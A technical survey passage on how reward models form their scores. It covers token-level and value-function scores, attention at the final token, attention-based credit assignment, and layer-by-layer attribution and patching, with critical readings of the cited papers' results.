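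Where the text is cut also matters. According to *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment* (2024), ordinary reward models remain accurate if the text stops at the end of a complete unit of meaning. But a low early score doesn't guarantee a low final one. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) found in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* that some nonsense texts score highly only at full length.

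Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* that standard training doesn't constrain the scores at tokens before the last, because the loss contains only the scores of whole responses. A reward model could output 0 at every earlier token and still reach the lowest possible loss. Real networks use the same weights at every position, which may be why their early scores are better than chance, but the training objective doesn't require them to be.

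One remedy is to apply the usual pairwise loss to the beginnings of the two responses as well, at every length. Each beginning gets the same label as its full response. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the gap between the scores of two beginnings then gives the probability that the first will turn out to be the start of the preferred response.

### Splitting a score along the text

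Early scores also offer a way to divide the final score among the tokens. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, apply an ordinary reward model's score head at every position and credit each token with the change from the position before:

*d*_k = *r*_k − *r*_(k−1)

Here *r*_k is the score at token *k*. Summing these changes adds and subtracts each intermediate score once, which leaves the final score minus the score of the prompt alone.

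The cancellation works for any intermediate numbers, including meaningless ones. In the Reddit summary from the previous section, this method credits "alone" with 2.10 points and the question mark with 2.07, although training gave the outputs at those tokens no meaning. Li and colleagues report that policies trained with these token-level rewards did better than policies given a single reward at the end. They also argue that the method leaves the best possible policy unchanged and that even a poor division of the reward among tokens can help training. The improvement therefore isn't strong evidence that the credit goes to the right tokens.

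Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, trains the intermediate scores to mean something. Temporally coherent reward modelling, developed at Meta, adds two penalties to the usual pairwise loss:

*L* = *L*_pair + 0.1 Σ (*r*_(k−1) − *r*_k)² + 0.01 Σ (*r*_k − *r*_K)²

The sums run over the tokens of both responses, and *K* is the last token. The first penalty discourages jumps in score between neighbouring tokens, and the second discourages scores that are far from the final one. In each bracket, training treats the later score as a fixed target, so the penalties pull earlier scores towards later ones.

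The aim is for the score at token *k* to equal the expected final score given the text so far. Many different responses can share the same beginning, and the causal mask forces the model to give that beginning a single score. If the final score is *Z* and the early score is *c*, the average squared error is

E[(*Z* − *c*)²] = Var(*Z*) + (E[*Z*] − *c*)²

The first term doesn't depend on *c*, so the error is smallest when *c* is the average of *Z*. The penalty on neighbouring tokens gives the same result, because if each score is the average of the possible next scores, then working backwards from the end makes every score an average of final scores. Reinforcement learning researchers call a function that predicts expected reward a *value function*.

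#### A four-token example

Suppose the prompt is "What is 6 × 7?" and every response in the training data begins "It is". Half continue with "42" and half with "48". After "42", nine responses in ten stop and score 4, and one in ten adds a false remark and scores −1, for an average of 3.5. After "48", nine in ten stop and score −2, and one in ten adds a correction and scores 3, for an average of −1.5. The average score for all responses that begin "It is" is therefore (3.5 − 1.5) / 2 = 1.

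| Token | Score, right answer | Change | Score, wrong answer | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It | 1.0 | +1.0 | 1.0 | +1.0 |
| is | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 42 or 48 | 3.5 | +2.5 | −1.5 | −2.5 |
| end marker | 4.0 | +0.5 | −2.0 | −0.5 |
| Total | | 4.0 | | −2.0 |

Nikulkov counts an empty response as 0, so "It" receives 1 point. Almost all of the difference between the two responses' scores comes from the number. The end marker also changes the score, because until it appears, more text could still add an error or a correction.

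The change in score at a token measures how much that token alters the expected outcome, which depends on how responses in the training data tend to continue. If wrong answers were rare after "It is", the score there would already be close to 3.5, and the correct answer "42" would raise it only slightly.

#### Accuracy halfway and at the end

Nikulkov trained standard and coherent reward models on the Skywork preference data and tested them on held-out pairs. The halfway columns give accuracy when the models compared only the first half of each response.

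| Base model | Standard, halfway | Coherent, halfway | Standard, end | Coherent, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 48.0 | 63.5 | 83.9 | 84.2 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 52.3 | 57.6 | 86.5 | 86.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 52.0 | 74.3 | 90.3 | 90.4 |
| Qwen3 32B | 60.1 | 88.9 | 93.5 | 93.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.1 | 84.7 | 92.6 | 92.5 |

After reading half the text, most standard models did close to no better than guessing. With the added penalties, the 32-billion-parameter model came within five points of its final accuracy at the halfway point, without losing any final accuracy. Implicit reward models did better halfway with some smaller base models (73.6% with Qwen3 0.6B), but their final accuracy was six to eleven points lower than the coherent models'.

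These results help interpret the experiments of Qi and colleagues, who used the same Skywork dataset. The first half of a response does contain most of what a model needs to predict the label, even though a standard model's score at that point doesn't reflect it. The results don't show what information the model uses from the first half, which could be an early mistake or just a habit of style. How much of the necessary information appears by then also depends on the data. When Nikulkov trained and tested coherent models on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, accuracy was 66.1% halfway through the response and 72.5% at the end.

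The penalties need small weights. In tests on Llama 3.1 8B with only the penalty for distance from the final score, a weight of 0.01 left final accuracy at 92.7%, while a weight of 1 reduced it to 72.8%.

The scores for partial text also only approximate the expected final score. If they were exact, the remaining error, which is the final score minus the current one, would not correlate with the current score. Nikulkov found a positive correlation. The higher an early score was, the more the final score tended to exceed it, so the early scores were not extreme enough. The error also didn't shrink to zero near the end of the text, because the end marker often caused a large jump in the score.

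ProcessBench is a harder test, in which a model must find the first wrong step in a maths solution. A coherent model trained on maths data with labels only for the final answer scored 44.9 out of 100, while the best model trained on step-by-step labels scored 78.3. A coherent model trained on the general Skywork data scored 23.7, so token-by-token changes in the score are not yet a reliable way to locate errors in text unlike the model's training data.

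### Responses that never reach an end marker

During reinforcement learning, some responses reach the length limit before the policy produces an end marker. Huang and colleagues set the limit at 53 tokens for their Reddit summaries. A summary without an end marker has no valid score, so their pipeline ignores the score head's output and assigns a fixed reward of −1. They suspect the original OpenAI project did the same, because its policy's summaries always ended within the limit.

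The fixed reward teaches the policy to finish in time, but it gives a good summary that runs one word over the same score as one that rambles. It also works as a penalty only if finished summaries score above −1. Huang and colleagues shifted the scores so that human-written summaries averaged 0, so good summaries will probably score above −1, but others may not. In one of their examples, a finished summary written by a model before reinforcement learning scored −3.4, which is lower than the fixed reward for running past the limit.

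## What does the final token attend to?

Information from the rest of the text can affect the score only if attention carries it to the last token. Researchers can record the attention weights there with almost no extra computation, but the weights don't necessarily show which words decided the score.

### How researchers compute and average the weights

Each attention sublayer contains several *heads*, which work in parallel. From the hidden state at each position, a head computes three vectors: a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*. At the readout token *T*, the weight on token *i* is

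α_i = exp(*q*_T · *k*_i / √*d*) / Σ_j exp(*q*_T · *k*_j / √*d*)

where *d* is the length of the key vectors and the sum runs over all positions up to *T*. The weights are positive and sum to 1. If three tokens have scaled dot products of 3, 1 and 0, their weights are 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The head then outputs the weighted sum α₁*v*₁ + … + α_T*v*_T.

Llama 3.1 8B, a common base for reward models, has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so its final token has 1,024 attention weights for every token in the text. Researchers average these into one number per token, but choose different layers. Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, average over the heads of the last layer. Dou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in the Context*, report averages for bands of four layers. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention*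 (2026) describes a related method for a language model that compares two responses. The method averages over the heads of one fixed layer at the token that identifies the winner.

Averaging attention weights across heads can hide what a single head does. If one head out of 32 puts a weight of 0.9 on a wrong word and the rest put 0.01 on it, the average is about 0.04, the same as if every head had put 0.04 on it.

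### Most of the weight goes to special tokens

Dou and colleagues trained a reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Its input consists of a start token, the context (the conversation so far, including the latest question), an end marker, the response and a second end marker. The model computes the score at the second end marker. The table gives the percentage of attention that each part received on validation data. The context column is the sum of five segments that they report separately.

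| Layers | Start token | Context | End marker | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 36 | 22 | 30 | 13 |
| 5–8 | 49 | 5 | 40 | 6 |
| 9–12 | 44 | 10 | 37 | 9 |
| 13–16 | 45 | 12 | 37 | 7 |
| 17–20 | 44 | 13 | 37 | 7 |
| 21–24 | 36 | 22 | 31 | 11 |
| 25–28 | 33 | 20 | 27 | 20 |

The start token and end marker together receive between 60% and 89% of the final token's attention. The published figure has only one column for end markers, between the context and the response, so it's unclear whether these percentages include the final token's attention to itself.

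The final token attends to the context at least as much as to the response in every band of layers except 5–8. The attention weights alone therefore don't support Dou and colleagues' conclusion that the reward model relies on the response and neglects the context.

### Does the reward model neglect the context?

Experiments that change the context provide better evidence. Dou and colleagues deleted more and more of the context, starting from the beginning. Accuracy was 72.0% with the full context, 71.9% with half of it deleted, 68.5% with 90% deleted and 61.8% with 97% deleted. They interpreted the small loss at 90% as a sign that the model has learned to judge the response without the context. But they also found that the information needed to judge a response tends to be near the end of the context, so a model that used the context well might also lose little accuracy until the last part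 was deleted. The drop of almost seven points between 90% and 97% suggests that this model does use the end of the context.

They also edited conversations so that a good response no longer fitted the question. In one, a user asked for tips on switching to a plant-based diet, and a response about meal planning scored 3.06. When they changed the question to ask about reducing environmental impact, the same response still scored 2.91. This is weak evidence, because the zero point of the scale can differ between prompts.

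A third test avoids that problem by comparing two responses to the same prompt. It uses a dataset in which changing the scenario reverses which response is better. The reward model failed to reverse its preference in 81% of cases. This is strong evidence of neglect, at least on prompts unlike the training data, and it doesn't depend on attention weights.

### Training the model to attend to the context

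Dou and colleagues' remedy, AttnRM, adds two terms to the usual pairwise loss:

*L* = *L*_pair − (β/2)(*Z*_chosen + *Z*_rejected) + (γ/2)(*J*_chosen + *J*_rejected)

*Z* is the final token's average attention to the relevant parts of the context, and *J* is the standard deviation of that attention across tokens. The first added term rewards attention to the context. The second discourages the model from doing so by putting a large weight on just a few tokens. Another language model, such as GPT-4o, finds the relevant parts by checking each of ten equal segments of the context.

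On RMB, a benchmark for reward models, the context's share of attention rose from 11–19%, depending on the layer, to 25–41%. Average accuracy on four test sets unlike the training data rose from 58.8% to 60.7%. An existing method, which averages the weights of several reward models, reached 60.1%. Dou and colleagues trained policies with the new and standard reward models, and GPT-4o compared the policies' answers on 100 prompts per task. The policy trained with the new model won 62 comparisons and lost 29 on summarisation, and won 38 and lost 22 on helpfulness.

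These gains don't prove that low attention caused the original errors. The added terms affect the whole network during training, and GPT-4o's choice of segments gives the model extra information. When Dou and colleagues applied the terms to the entire context instead, the policy won 57.5% of decided comparisons on familiar prompts, down from 63.8%. Since this is still above half, the extra information probably explains only part of the gain. More attention isn't always better, since a very large β led to a worse policy than the standard reward model did.

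### Attention when the verdict is right and when it is wrong

Dou and colleagues also compared the standard reward model's attention on RMB pairs it judged correctly and incorrectly. They report that it attends more to the context when it is right. However, their figures only show how attention is divided within the context, with shares that add up to about 100% in both cases, so they can't show whether total attention to the context differs. In layers 5–8, attention within the context fell earlier when the model was right. The first two of ten segments received 37% of it in correct decisions and 16% in incorrect ones, while the last segment received 13% in correct decisions and 23% in incorrect ones.

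*Alleviating Attention Hacking in Discriminative Reward Modeling through Interaction Distillation* (Zang, 2025) reports a similar pattern across the prompt and response together. The paper divides each text into ten equal stages and adds up the attention from start to finish. The total rose steadily in correctly judged texts but jumped in the late stages of misjudged ones. This is a correlation, and difficult pairs could cause both the late jump in attention and the errors.

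Zang then masked growing parts of the text from the front. Accuracy stayed stable at first and fell sharply only after 80% of the text was masked. He attributes the focus on late tokens to the causal mask, which he describes as preventing interaction with preceding tokens. The mask actually blocks attention to later tokens, so the final token can attend to everything before it. The mask does, however, prevent the prompt's hidden states from incorporating information from the response.

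Qi and colleagues found that the first half of a response is enough to train on. This is compatible with the masking result if the preference signal appears in several places. In addition, Zang's texts include the prompt, so the first 80% of a text may be mostly earlier conversation.

Zang's remedy, *interaction distillation*, uses a smaller language model without a causal mask as a teacher. The teacher was already trained to judge whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. It reads the chosen and rejected texts together, which gives attention weights within each text and between the two. While the reward model trains, the method computes the corresponding weights from its queries and keys and penalises their distance from the teacher's. The finished reward model still scores each text alone and needs no extra computation.

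Average accuracy across six categories from RMB and RewardBench rose from 64.8% to 68.1%. Reasoning improved most, from 61.4% to 67.2%, while helpfulness on RMB rose only from 56.7% to 57.1%. Policies trained with the new reward model won 61% to 66% of decided comparisons against policies trained with a standard one. Leaving out the weights within each text reduced the average win rate by 8.3 points, and leaving out those between texts reduced it by 2.4. Because the method changes attention at every token, these results are little evidence about the final token in particular.

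### Sharing out the reward by attention

Chan and colleagues put the final token's weights to practical use. In ordinary RLHF, the policy receives the reward model's score only at the end of a response, which makes it hard to learn which tokens earned it. Their method, Attention Based Credit, gives token *t* the reward

*r*_t = β α_t *r*

where *r* is the score for the whole response and β is between 0 and 1. The last token also receives the remaining (1 − β)*r*. The weights α come from the last layer, rescaled to sum to 1 over the response.

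Chan and colleagues compared this with a single reward at the end and with an equal reward for every token. The table gives the average reward during training.

| Task | Single reward | Equal shares | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 7.21 | 6.60 | 8.32 |
| Summaries | 9.03 | 9.03 | 9.18 |
| Dialogue | 5.78 | 6.44 | 6.55 |

On dialogue, splitting the reward equally among tokens provided most of the benefit, so the gain came mainly from giving every token some reward. On summaries, the differences were within the margin of error. The attention weights had a clear advantage only on film reviews, where the scorer was a small sentiment classifier, whose task is much simpler than judging the quality of an answer.

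*SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reran the film review and dialogue tasks with Chan and colleagues' code, and the two baselines swapped order on both. Equal shares beat the single reward on film reviews (7.73 against 6.86) and lost to it on dialogue (6.17 against 6.93). These are test scores after training instead of averages during it, but the reversal suggests that modest differences between such methods aren't reliable.

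Cao and colleagues propose using Shapley values instead of attention. The Shapley value of a word or phrase is the average change in the score from adding it to a partial text, over every order in which the parts could be added. Unlike an attention weight, it can be negative. Computing exact values would require scoring every combination of parts, so Cao and colleagues approximate them. Language models acting as judges preferred the policy trained with Shapley values to the one trained with attention in 60.3% of comparisons on summaries and 54.9% on dialogue.

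In *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization*, Koo, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that neither attention nor Shapley-based credit was consistently better. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, attention gave a higher average reward than Shapley-based credit (6.24 against 5.91) but a lower win rate (51.4% against 54.0%). On UltraFeedback, attention gave a lower average reward (4.42 against 4.46) but a higher win rate (61.4% against 53.8%). Attention beat the single reward on both datasets.

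Success in training is a poor test of whether the weights identify the right tokens. Chan and colleagues prove that their method leaves the best possible policy unchanged, but the proof would work for any set of weights, including random ones. Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, provide a more striking example. They define a token's influence as the change in the score when a neutral token replaces it:

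*I*_i = *R*(original text) − *R*(text with token *i* replaced)

A gradient approximates every token's influence on the score in one pass. Policies solved 53.8% of maths problems on average when tokens received credit according to the size of their influence, and 52.6% when credit also depended on whether the token raised or lowered the score. Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients*, add that a token's importance to the score doesn't determine whether the policy should produce it more often, because making one token more likely makes its competitors less likely.

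### Why attention isn't the same as reliance

Cao and colleagues show how attention-based credit is distributed across a film review that ends by praising a "deeply powerful and moving story". The final full stop gets a large share of the credit, and important earlier words get almost none. Their own method gives the most credit, 4.0 points, to "moving".

The argument for reading attention as an explanation is that the weights are part of the computation. Chan and colleagues argue that the weights show which tokens the model focuses on when it makes a prediction. If a head gives a token almost no weight, that token's value vector normally adds almost nothing to the head's output at that position. Cao and colleagues object that attention isn't theoretically guaranteed to divide credit fairly, that last-layer attention misses processing in earlier layers, and that the weights can't be negative.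 Koo and colleagues cite Jain and Wallace's *Attention is not Explanation* (2019) to warn that attention to a token may not correspond to its effect on the output.

The start token can receive a lot of attention even though its value vectors carry no information about the prompt or response. It comes first, so the causal mask prevents its hidden state from depending on any later text, and its value vector in each head is the same for every input. A head that puts most of its weight there has little left for other tokens, so it passes on little information about the text. The amount of weight can still vary with the text, so attention to the start token can affect the score. But we can learn almost nothing about which words mattered from the 33% to 49% of attention that the start token received in Dou and colleagues' reward model.

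The end marker after the context is different because its hidden state can contain a summary of everything before it. ArmoRM's gate depends on this, since it chooses its weights from the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. Some of the 27% to 40% of attention on the end marker may therefore bring in information from the context, which makes the low share of attention that goes directly to the context harder to interpret.

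Any intermediate token can relay information to the final token. Suppose a head in layer 10 moves information about the word "moving" to the full stop, and a head in layer 31 moves it from the full stop to the final token. In the last layers, the final token's attention weight would then be large on the full stop and almost zero on "moving", even though the score depends on that word. This happens because the hidden states that later layers attend to already mix information from many tokens.

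The size and direction of the value vectors matter too. In a reward model, the direct contribution of token *i* to the score through one head is

*c*_i = α_i *w* · (*O* *v*_i)

where *O* is the matrix that maps the head's output into the residual stream and *w* is the reward direction, with the final normalisation treated as part of *w*. The table works through an invented example.

| Token | Attention weight | *w* · (*O* *v*) | Contribution to the score |
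|---|---|---|---|
| Start token | 0.80 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| "moving" | 0.05 | 4.0 | 0.20 |
| "disturbing" | 0.05 | −3.0 | −0.15 |

The start token has sixteen times the weight of "moving" but contributes less than half as much, and the two words with equal weights push the score in opposite directions. This calculation is a form of attribution, so it misses any effect that passes through later layers.

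### What an intervention would have to show

To find out whether the score relies on a head, researchers have to change what the head does. *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026) describes activation patching for single heads in models that process images and text. The procedure replaces one head's output with the output it produced in a run on another input.

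The two responses in a preference pair are the natural inputs for swapping activations in a reward model. They usually differ in length, so their tokens don't line up, but each has exactly one readout token. A researcher could swap a single head's output at that token and measure the change in the score. If the swap consistently narrowed the gap between the two responses' scores across many pairs, that would be evidence that the head contributes to the verdict.

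Linking the effect to particular words would take a further step, such as blocking the head's attention from the readout token to those words. The method of blocking matters because attention weights sum to 1. Setting a weight to zero after the softmax reduces the total, while blocking the token before the softmax shifts its weight to other tokens. Wu and colleagues had a similar problem when choosing a neutral replacement token. Training with a padding token as the replacement gave 53.8% accuracy on maths, but an end-of-turn marker gave 50.3%, probably because the marker itself affects the reward model's score.

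The experiment would also need comparison heads, because a large effect alone doesn't show that the selection method found the right heads. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026), switching off heads selected by patching reduced a language model's accuracy on reasoning problems from 65.6% to 0%. But switching off randomly selected heads also reduced it to 37.5%, and switching off heads selected by the same procedure with random activations reduced it to 12.5%.

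No published study appears to have intervened on single attention heads at the final token of a reward model. The closest work is by Nadaf, who patched Skywork's model and ArmoRM by replacing an entire attention sublayer at every position in the text. This method can show that a layer's attention affects the score, but not which head is responsible or whether the effect comes from what the final token attends to.

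## At what depth in the network is the verdict formed?

Attention can bring information to the last token in any of the 32 layers of Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2. Nadaf studied at what depth that information turns into a score in this model and in ArmoRM, using about 695 preference pairs from RewardBench: 200 each for helpfulness, safety and correctness, and 95 for verbosity.

### One term for each sublayer

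The score is a constant plus one term for the readout token's initial vector and one for each sublayer's output. Write *e* for the initial vector, and *a*_ℓ and *m*_ℓ for the outputs of the attention and feed-forward sublayers in layer ℓ. The numbering starts at 0, so the last layer is layer 31. The score is then

*r* = *b* + *w* · *e* + Σ (*w* · *a*_ℓ + *w* · *m*_ℓ)

For a preference pair, subtract the rejected response's score from the chosen one's. The constant *b* cancels. If both texts end with the same marker, *e* is the same in both and its term cancels too. That leaves 64 terms, one for each sublayer:

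gap = Σ (*A*_ℓ + *M*_ℓ)

*A*_ℓ is *w* · *a*_ℓ for the chosen response minus *w* · *a*_ℓ for the rejected one, and *M*_ℓ is the same difference for the feed-forward sublayer.

The split ignores the normalisation just before the score head. That step divides the hidden state by a measure of its size, which differs from text to text, so the 64 terms match the true gap only approximately.

### Reading the score before the last layer

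Nadaf's *reward lens* applies the score head to the readout token's hidden state after an earlier layer, as if the network ended there. It adapts the *logit lens*, which does the same with the output layer of an ordinary language model. For a preference pair, the lens shows the running total of the 64 terms up to that layer. The total starts at 0 and ends at the final gap.

Nadaf records the first layer at which the total reaches half its final value, as a fraction of the network's depth. If every layer contributed equally, this fraction would be 0.5. The table gives its mean and standard deviation across pairs, along with the average size of the final gap in each model's own units.

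| Pairs | Skywork, depth | Skywork, final gap | ArmoRM, depth | ArmoRM, final gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.90 ± 0.13 | 6.4 | 0.73 ± 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Safety | 0.90 ± 0.11 | 9.4 | 0.78 ± 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Correctness | 0.91 ± 0.11 | 4.5 | 0.64 ± 0.34 | 0.02 |
| Verbosity | 0.93 ± 0.06 | 5.2 | 0.68 ± 0.24 | 0.05 |

In Skywork's model, the score gap between the two responses in a pair reaches half its final size at around the 29th of 32 layers, whatever the pairs test. In ArmoRM, it gets there several layers earlier on average, but the depth varies much more from pair to pair. Nadaf attributes this variation to ArmoRM's 19 objectives and its gate.

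The variation could also come from the measurement. ArmoRM has no single reward direction, because its gate weights the objectives differently for each prompt. Nadaf used the plain average of the 19 directions instead, so the lens tracked a quantity that ArmoRM doesn't output. The halfway rule is also unreliable when the final gap is small, as these two invented pairs show:

| Layers completed | 8 | 16 | 24 | 29 | 32 | Depth recorded |
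|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair with a large final gap | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 6.0 | 0.91 |
| Pair with a small final gap | 0.25 | −0.3 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.4 | 0.25 |

The second pair gets a depth of 0.25 because an early fluctuation exceeded half of 0.4, even though the lens later scored the wrong response higher. ArmoRM's correctness pairs have the smallest average gap, the earliest average depth and the widest spread, which is what such fluctuations would produce.

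The Skywork result is more solid, but the missing normalisation could affect it. Hidden states usually grow from layer to layer, so without normalisation, late layers can seem to contribute more. The usual logit lens, as defined in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), includes normalisation. Nadaf reports that applying it at every layer doesn't noticeably change the depths.

Nadaf also compared the two models' curves on one pair each for helpfulness, safety and correctness, and found correlations of 0.81 to 0.85. These are weak evidence that the two models form preferences in the same way, because both curves have to start near 0 and end at the final gap, so some correlation is almost guaranteed.

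### Why a verdict could be present earlier than the lens shows

The lens uses the same *w* at every layer, but training fits *w* only to the final hidden state. Suppose the hidden state has two entries and *w* = (0, 1), so the lens reads only the second. If layer 10 encodes the fact that an answer is wrong in the first entry only, the lens score won't reflect it until a later layer copies that information to the second entry. If this happens at layer 30, the verdict will seem to form there, twenty layers after the network computed it.

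The training loss contains only the final score, so it doesn't directly constrain what the score head would output at earlier layers or earlier tokens.

Researchers can correct the mismatch by training a translator for each layer. *One Size Does Not Fit All* (2026) describes the usual form, a square matrix plus an offset that converts a middle layer's hidden state into the coordinates the output layer uses. Lenses with such a translator are called *tuned lenses*.

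The correction can be large. *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) tested early predictions in Mistral 7B, an ordinary language model with 32 layers. The table shows how often the token predicted at an earlier layer matched the full model's prediction, first with the final output layer reused unchanged and then with a version trained briefly for that earlier layer.

| Layer | Final output layer reused | Output layer trained for this depth |
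|---|---|---|
| 15 | 5.5% | 30.2% |
| 23 | 19.6% | 40.4% |
| 27 | 33.7% | 49.4% |

At layer 15, the fixed readout missed most of what a trained one could find. A reward model's score is a much simpler output than a choice among tens of thousands of tokens, so these numbers may not apply to reward models. But the result shows that a fixed readout can detect information only several layers after it first appears. So although the gap appears along *w* at a depth of 0.90 in Skywork's model, the network may have formed its preference well before that.

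### Attribution and patching give different answers

For each pair, Nadaf also ranked the sublayers by the size of their terms. In Skywork's model, the feed-forward sublayer of layer 31 was among the top ten in at least 198 of 200 pairs for each of helpfulness, safety and correctness, and the one in layer 30 was among them in at least 195. The third most frequent sublayer was in layer 29 for helpfulness and safety and in layer 28 for correctness. In ArmoRM, layer 31 was again in the top ten for almost every pair, but the second most frequent sublayer appeared in only 139 to 152 pairs. For safety, the second most frequent was the feed-forward sublayer of layer 12.

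Skywork's top ten sublayers are nearly the same for all four kinds of pair. Any two of its four lists share at least nine sublayers, while any two of ArmoRM's share six to eight. Skywork's overlap is consistent with a single mechanism for all kinds of quality, but it would also occur if the last few sublayers wrote large vectors for every text.

These rankings are not independent support for the lens result, since the lens adds up the same terms. Patching provides a different kind of evidence. Nadaf patched outputs from the rejected response into the chosen one, one sublayer at a time. Doing this for all 64 sublayers takes about half an hour per pair, and Nadaf did it for only one pair per dimension in each model. For the helpfulness pair in Skywork's model, the largest values were:

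| Rank | Attribution | Patching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Feed-forward, layer 31: 5.60 | Feed-forward, layer 0: 30.31 |
| 2 | Feed-forward, layer 30: 1.90 | Feed-forward, layer 1: 11.53 |
| 3 | Feed-forward, layer 29: 0.91 | Attention, layer 0: 6.09 |

The late feed-forward sublayers that ranked highest by attribution had patching effects close to zero. For the correctness pair, the largest patching effects were in attention in the middle of the network, with 15.75 in layer 11, 13.94 in layer 9 and 13.03 in layer 14.

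Nadaf summarised the disagreement between the two methods with rank correlations across the 64 sublayers. A value of 1 means the methods rank the sublayers identically, and −1 means one ranking is the reverse of the other.

| Pair | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | +0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | +0.075 |
| Mean | −0.256 | −0.027 |

The Skywork helpfulness correlation has a p-value of 0.0002, but this calculation treats the 64 sublayers as independent observations. It also covers only one pair of texts, so it isn't evidence that other pairs would give the same result. Ordinary correlation, which uses values instead of ranks, is +0.42 for ArmoRM's correctness pair. Nadaf attributes this to individual sublayers with extreme values.

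### Does redundancy explain the disagreement?

Nadaf's explanation is redundancy. Parallel paths compensate for a disturbed late sublayer, but nothing later in the network can repair damage to an early one. Late sublayers would then have large attribution terms but small patching effects, and early ones the reverse.

This can't be right for the last feed-forward sublayer. Only the final normalisation and the score head come after it, so swapping its output at the readout token can't change any other sublayer's output. Before normalisation, the swap must move the score by exactly the sublayer's attribution term for the pair. If that term is 5.60, the patching effect should also be about 5.60.

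A simpler explanation is that the swap often misses the readout token. The two responses usually differ in length, and Nadaf's code copies outputs position by position, stopping at the end of the shorter text. If the chosen response has 120 tokens and the rejected one has 80, the last 40 positions keep their original outputs, including the readout token. In the last layer, a change at any other position can't reach the score, so the effect is exactly zero. Most of the effect also disappears in the layers just before the last, because few attention layers remain to carry a change from earlier positions to the readout token.

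If the chosen response is shorter, its readout token receives an output from the middle of the rejected response. The score head isn't trained to score mid-response tokens, so the effect is hard to interpret.

The large effects in the first layers also have a simpler explanation. Suppose the chosen response begins "Paris is" and the rejected one begins "The capital". After a swap in layer 0, the position of "Paris" still holds the initial vector for "Paris" but has the feed-forward output for "The". The same happens at every later position that both responses have, and the remaining 31 layers process this mixture. The score can change a lot because the swap garbled the model's representation of the text, even if layer 0 plays no part in judging it.

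The size of the largest effect supports this reading. Replacing the whole chosen response with the rejected one would change the score by the gap between their scores, which averaged 6.4 on helpfulness pairs. Replacing a single sublayer's output changed it by 30.31, almost five times that average. Unless this pair had an unusually large gap, the swap created an internal state that neither response would produce, rather than making the reward model score the chosen response like the rejected one.

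Nadaf's toolkit includes a check for such cases. It measures how far a patched output lies from the outputs the sublayer normally produces, and flags patched outputs that are unusual and have a large effect. Applying it to the effect of 30.31 would directly test the two explanations.

A cleaner experiment would keep the positions aligned. It could patch only the readout token, as proposed for attention heads in the previous section. Or it could use pairs that differ in a single word, such as the "superposition" and "entanglement" sentences in RM-Bench, provided both words split into the same number of tokens.

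Attribution and causal effect can still differ, because attribution leaves out indirect effects. The negative correlations add little evidence that they do, because they come from six patching runs in which the swap often misses the token where the score is read.

### Other layer-by-layer studies of reward models

In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) looked for the neurons (entries of the inner vector in a feed-forward sublayer) behind helpfulness and harmlessness preferences. They trained 54 small reward models, with up to 1.7 billion parameters, each on the helpful part, the harmless part or all of Anthropic's preference data. In each model they selected the 10% of neurons with the highest average activation on the relevant data.

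Most of these neurons were in the upper layers. The sets selected from the helpful and harmless models overlapped by about half (shared neurons divided by all neurons in either set). When Tanwar and Atanasova drew neurons at random but kept the same number per layer, the overlap was still 30%. Two random tenths of a whole network would overlap by only about 5%, so the selected neurons must be concentrated in a small share of the layers. The selection rule may contribute to this, because it favours layers where activations are generally large.

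Setting the selected neurons to zero lowered the harmless models' average accuracy on safety tests by about 12 points and the helpful models' accuracy on helpfulness tests by about 7 points. Accuracy on the opposite kind of test went up. Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that the neurons promote one objective and suppress the other.

The results also fit a simpler explanation, in which the neurons make scores more extreme in general. The harmless models' accuracy fell from 98.7% to 71.2% on prompts that a model should refuse, and rose from 5.8% to 32.8% on harmless prompts that sound dangerous. Both figures moved towards the 50% expected from guessing, and the scores moved towards zero. The upper-layer neurons therefore affect the verdict, but the experiment doesn't show what each one contributes.

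*Preference Instability in Reward Models* compares layers for detecting altered inputs on which a reward model loses its correct preference, and for repairing that preference. Detectors that used sparse autoencoder features worked about equally well at every layer tested. Repair depended much more on depth. Adding a fixed correction to the raw hidden state in deeper layers left ordinary inputs mostly unharmed, but almost never restored the correct preference on altered ones, even though detection worked at those layers. A learned correction to the sparse features worked at all layers.

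Studies of ordinary language models reach different conclusions about depth, partly because they measure different things. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that probes for detecting whether an answer is correct worked best between 46% and 75% of the way through larger models, but at the final layer in the GPT-2 family. A probe given only the answer's length did little better than chance. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) reports that a policy's hidden states for preferred and rejected responses became easier to tell apart with depth. However, it measured the overall similarity between states, which can reflect many properties besides quality.

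*Alignment is Localized* (2025) places the effect of preference training in a single middle layer. The experiment swapped activations between a base model and a preference-trained version of it, and measured the change in the probability of preferred responses. The effect peaked at layer 8 of 16. A LASSO regression then kept only layer 8 as a predictor, but this is weaker support than it seems, because LASSO favours solutions with few predictors and often keeps just one of several correlated ones. Neighbouring layers are usually correlated. The study also used one pair of models and a small part of its dataset.

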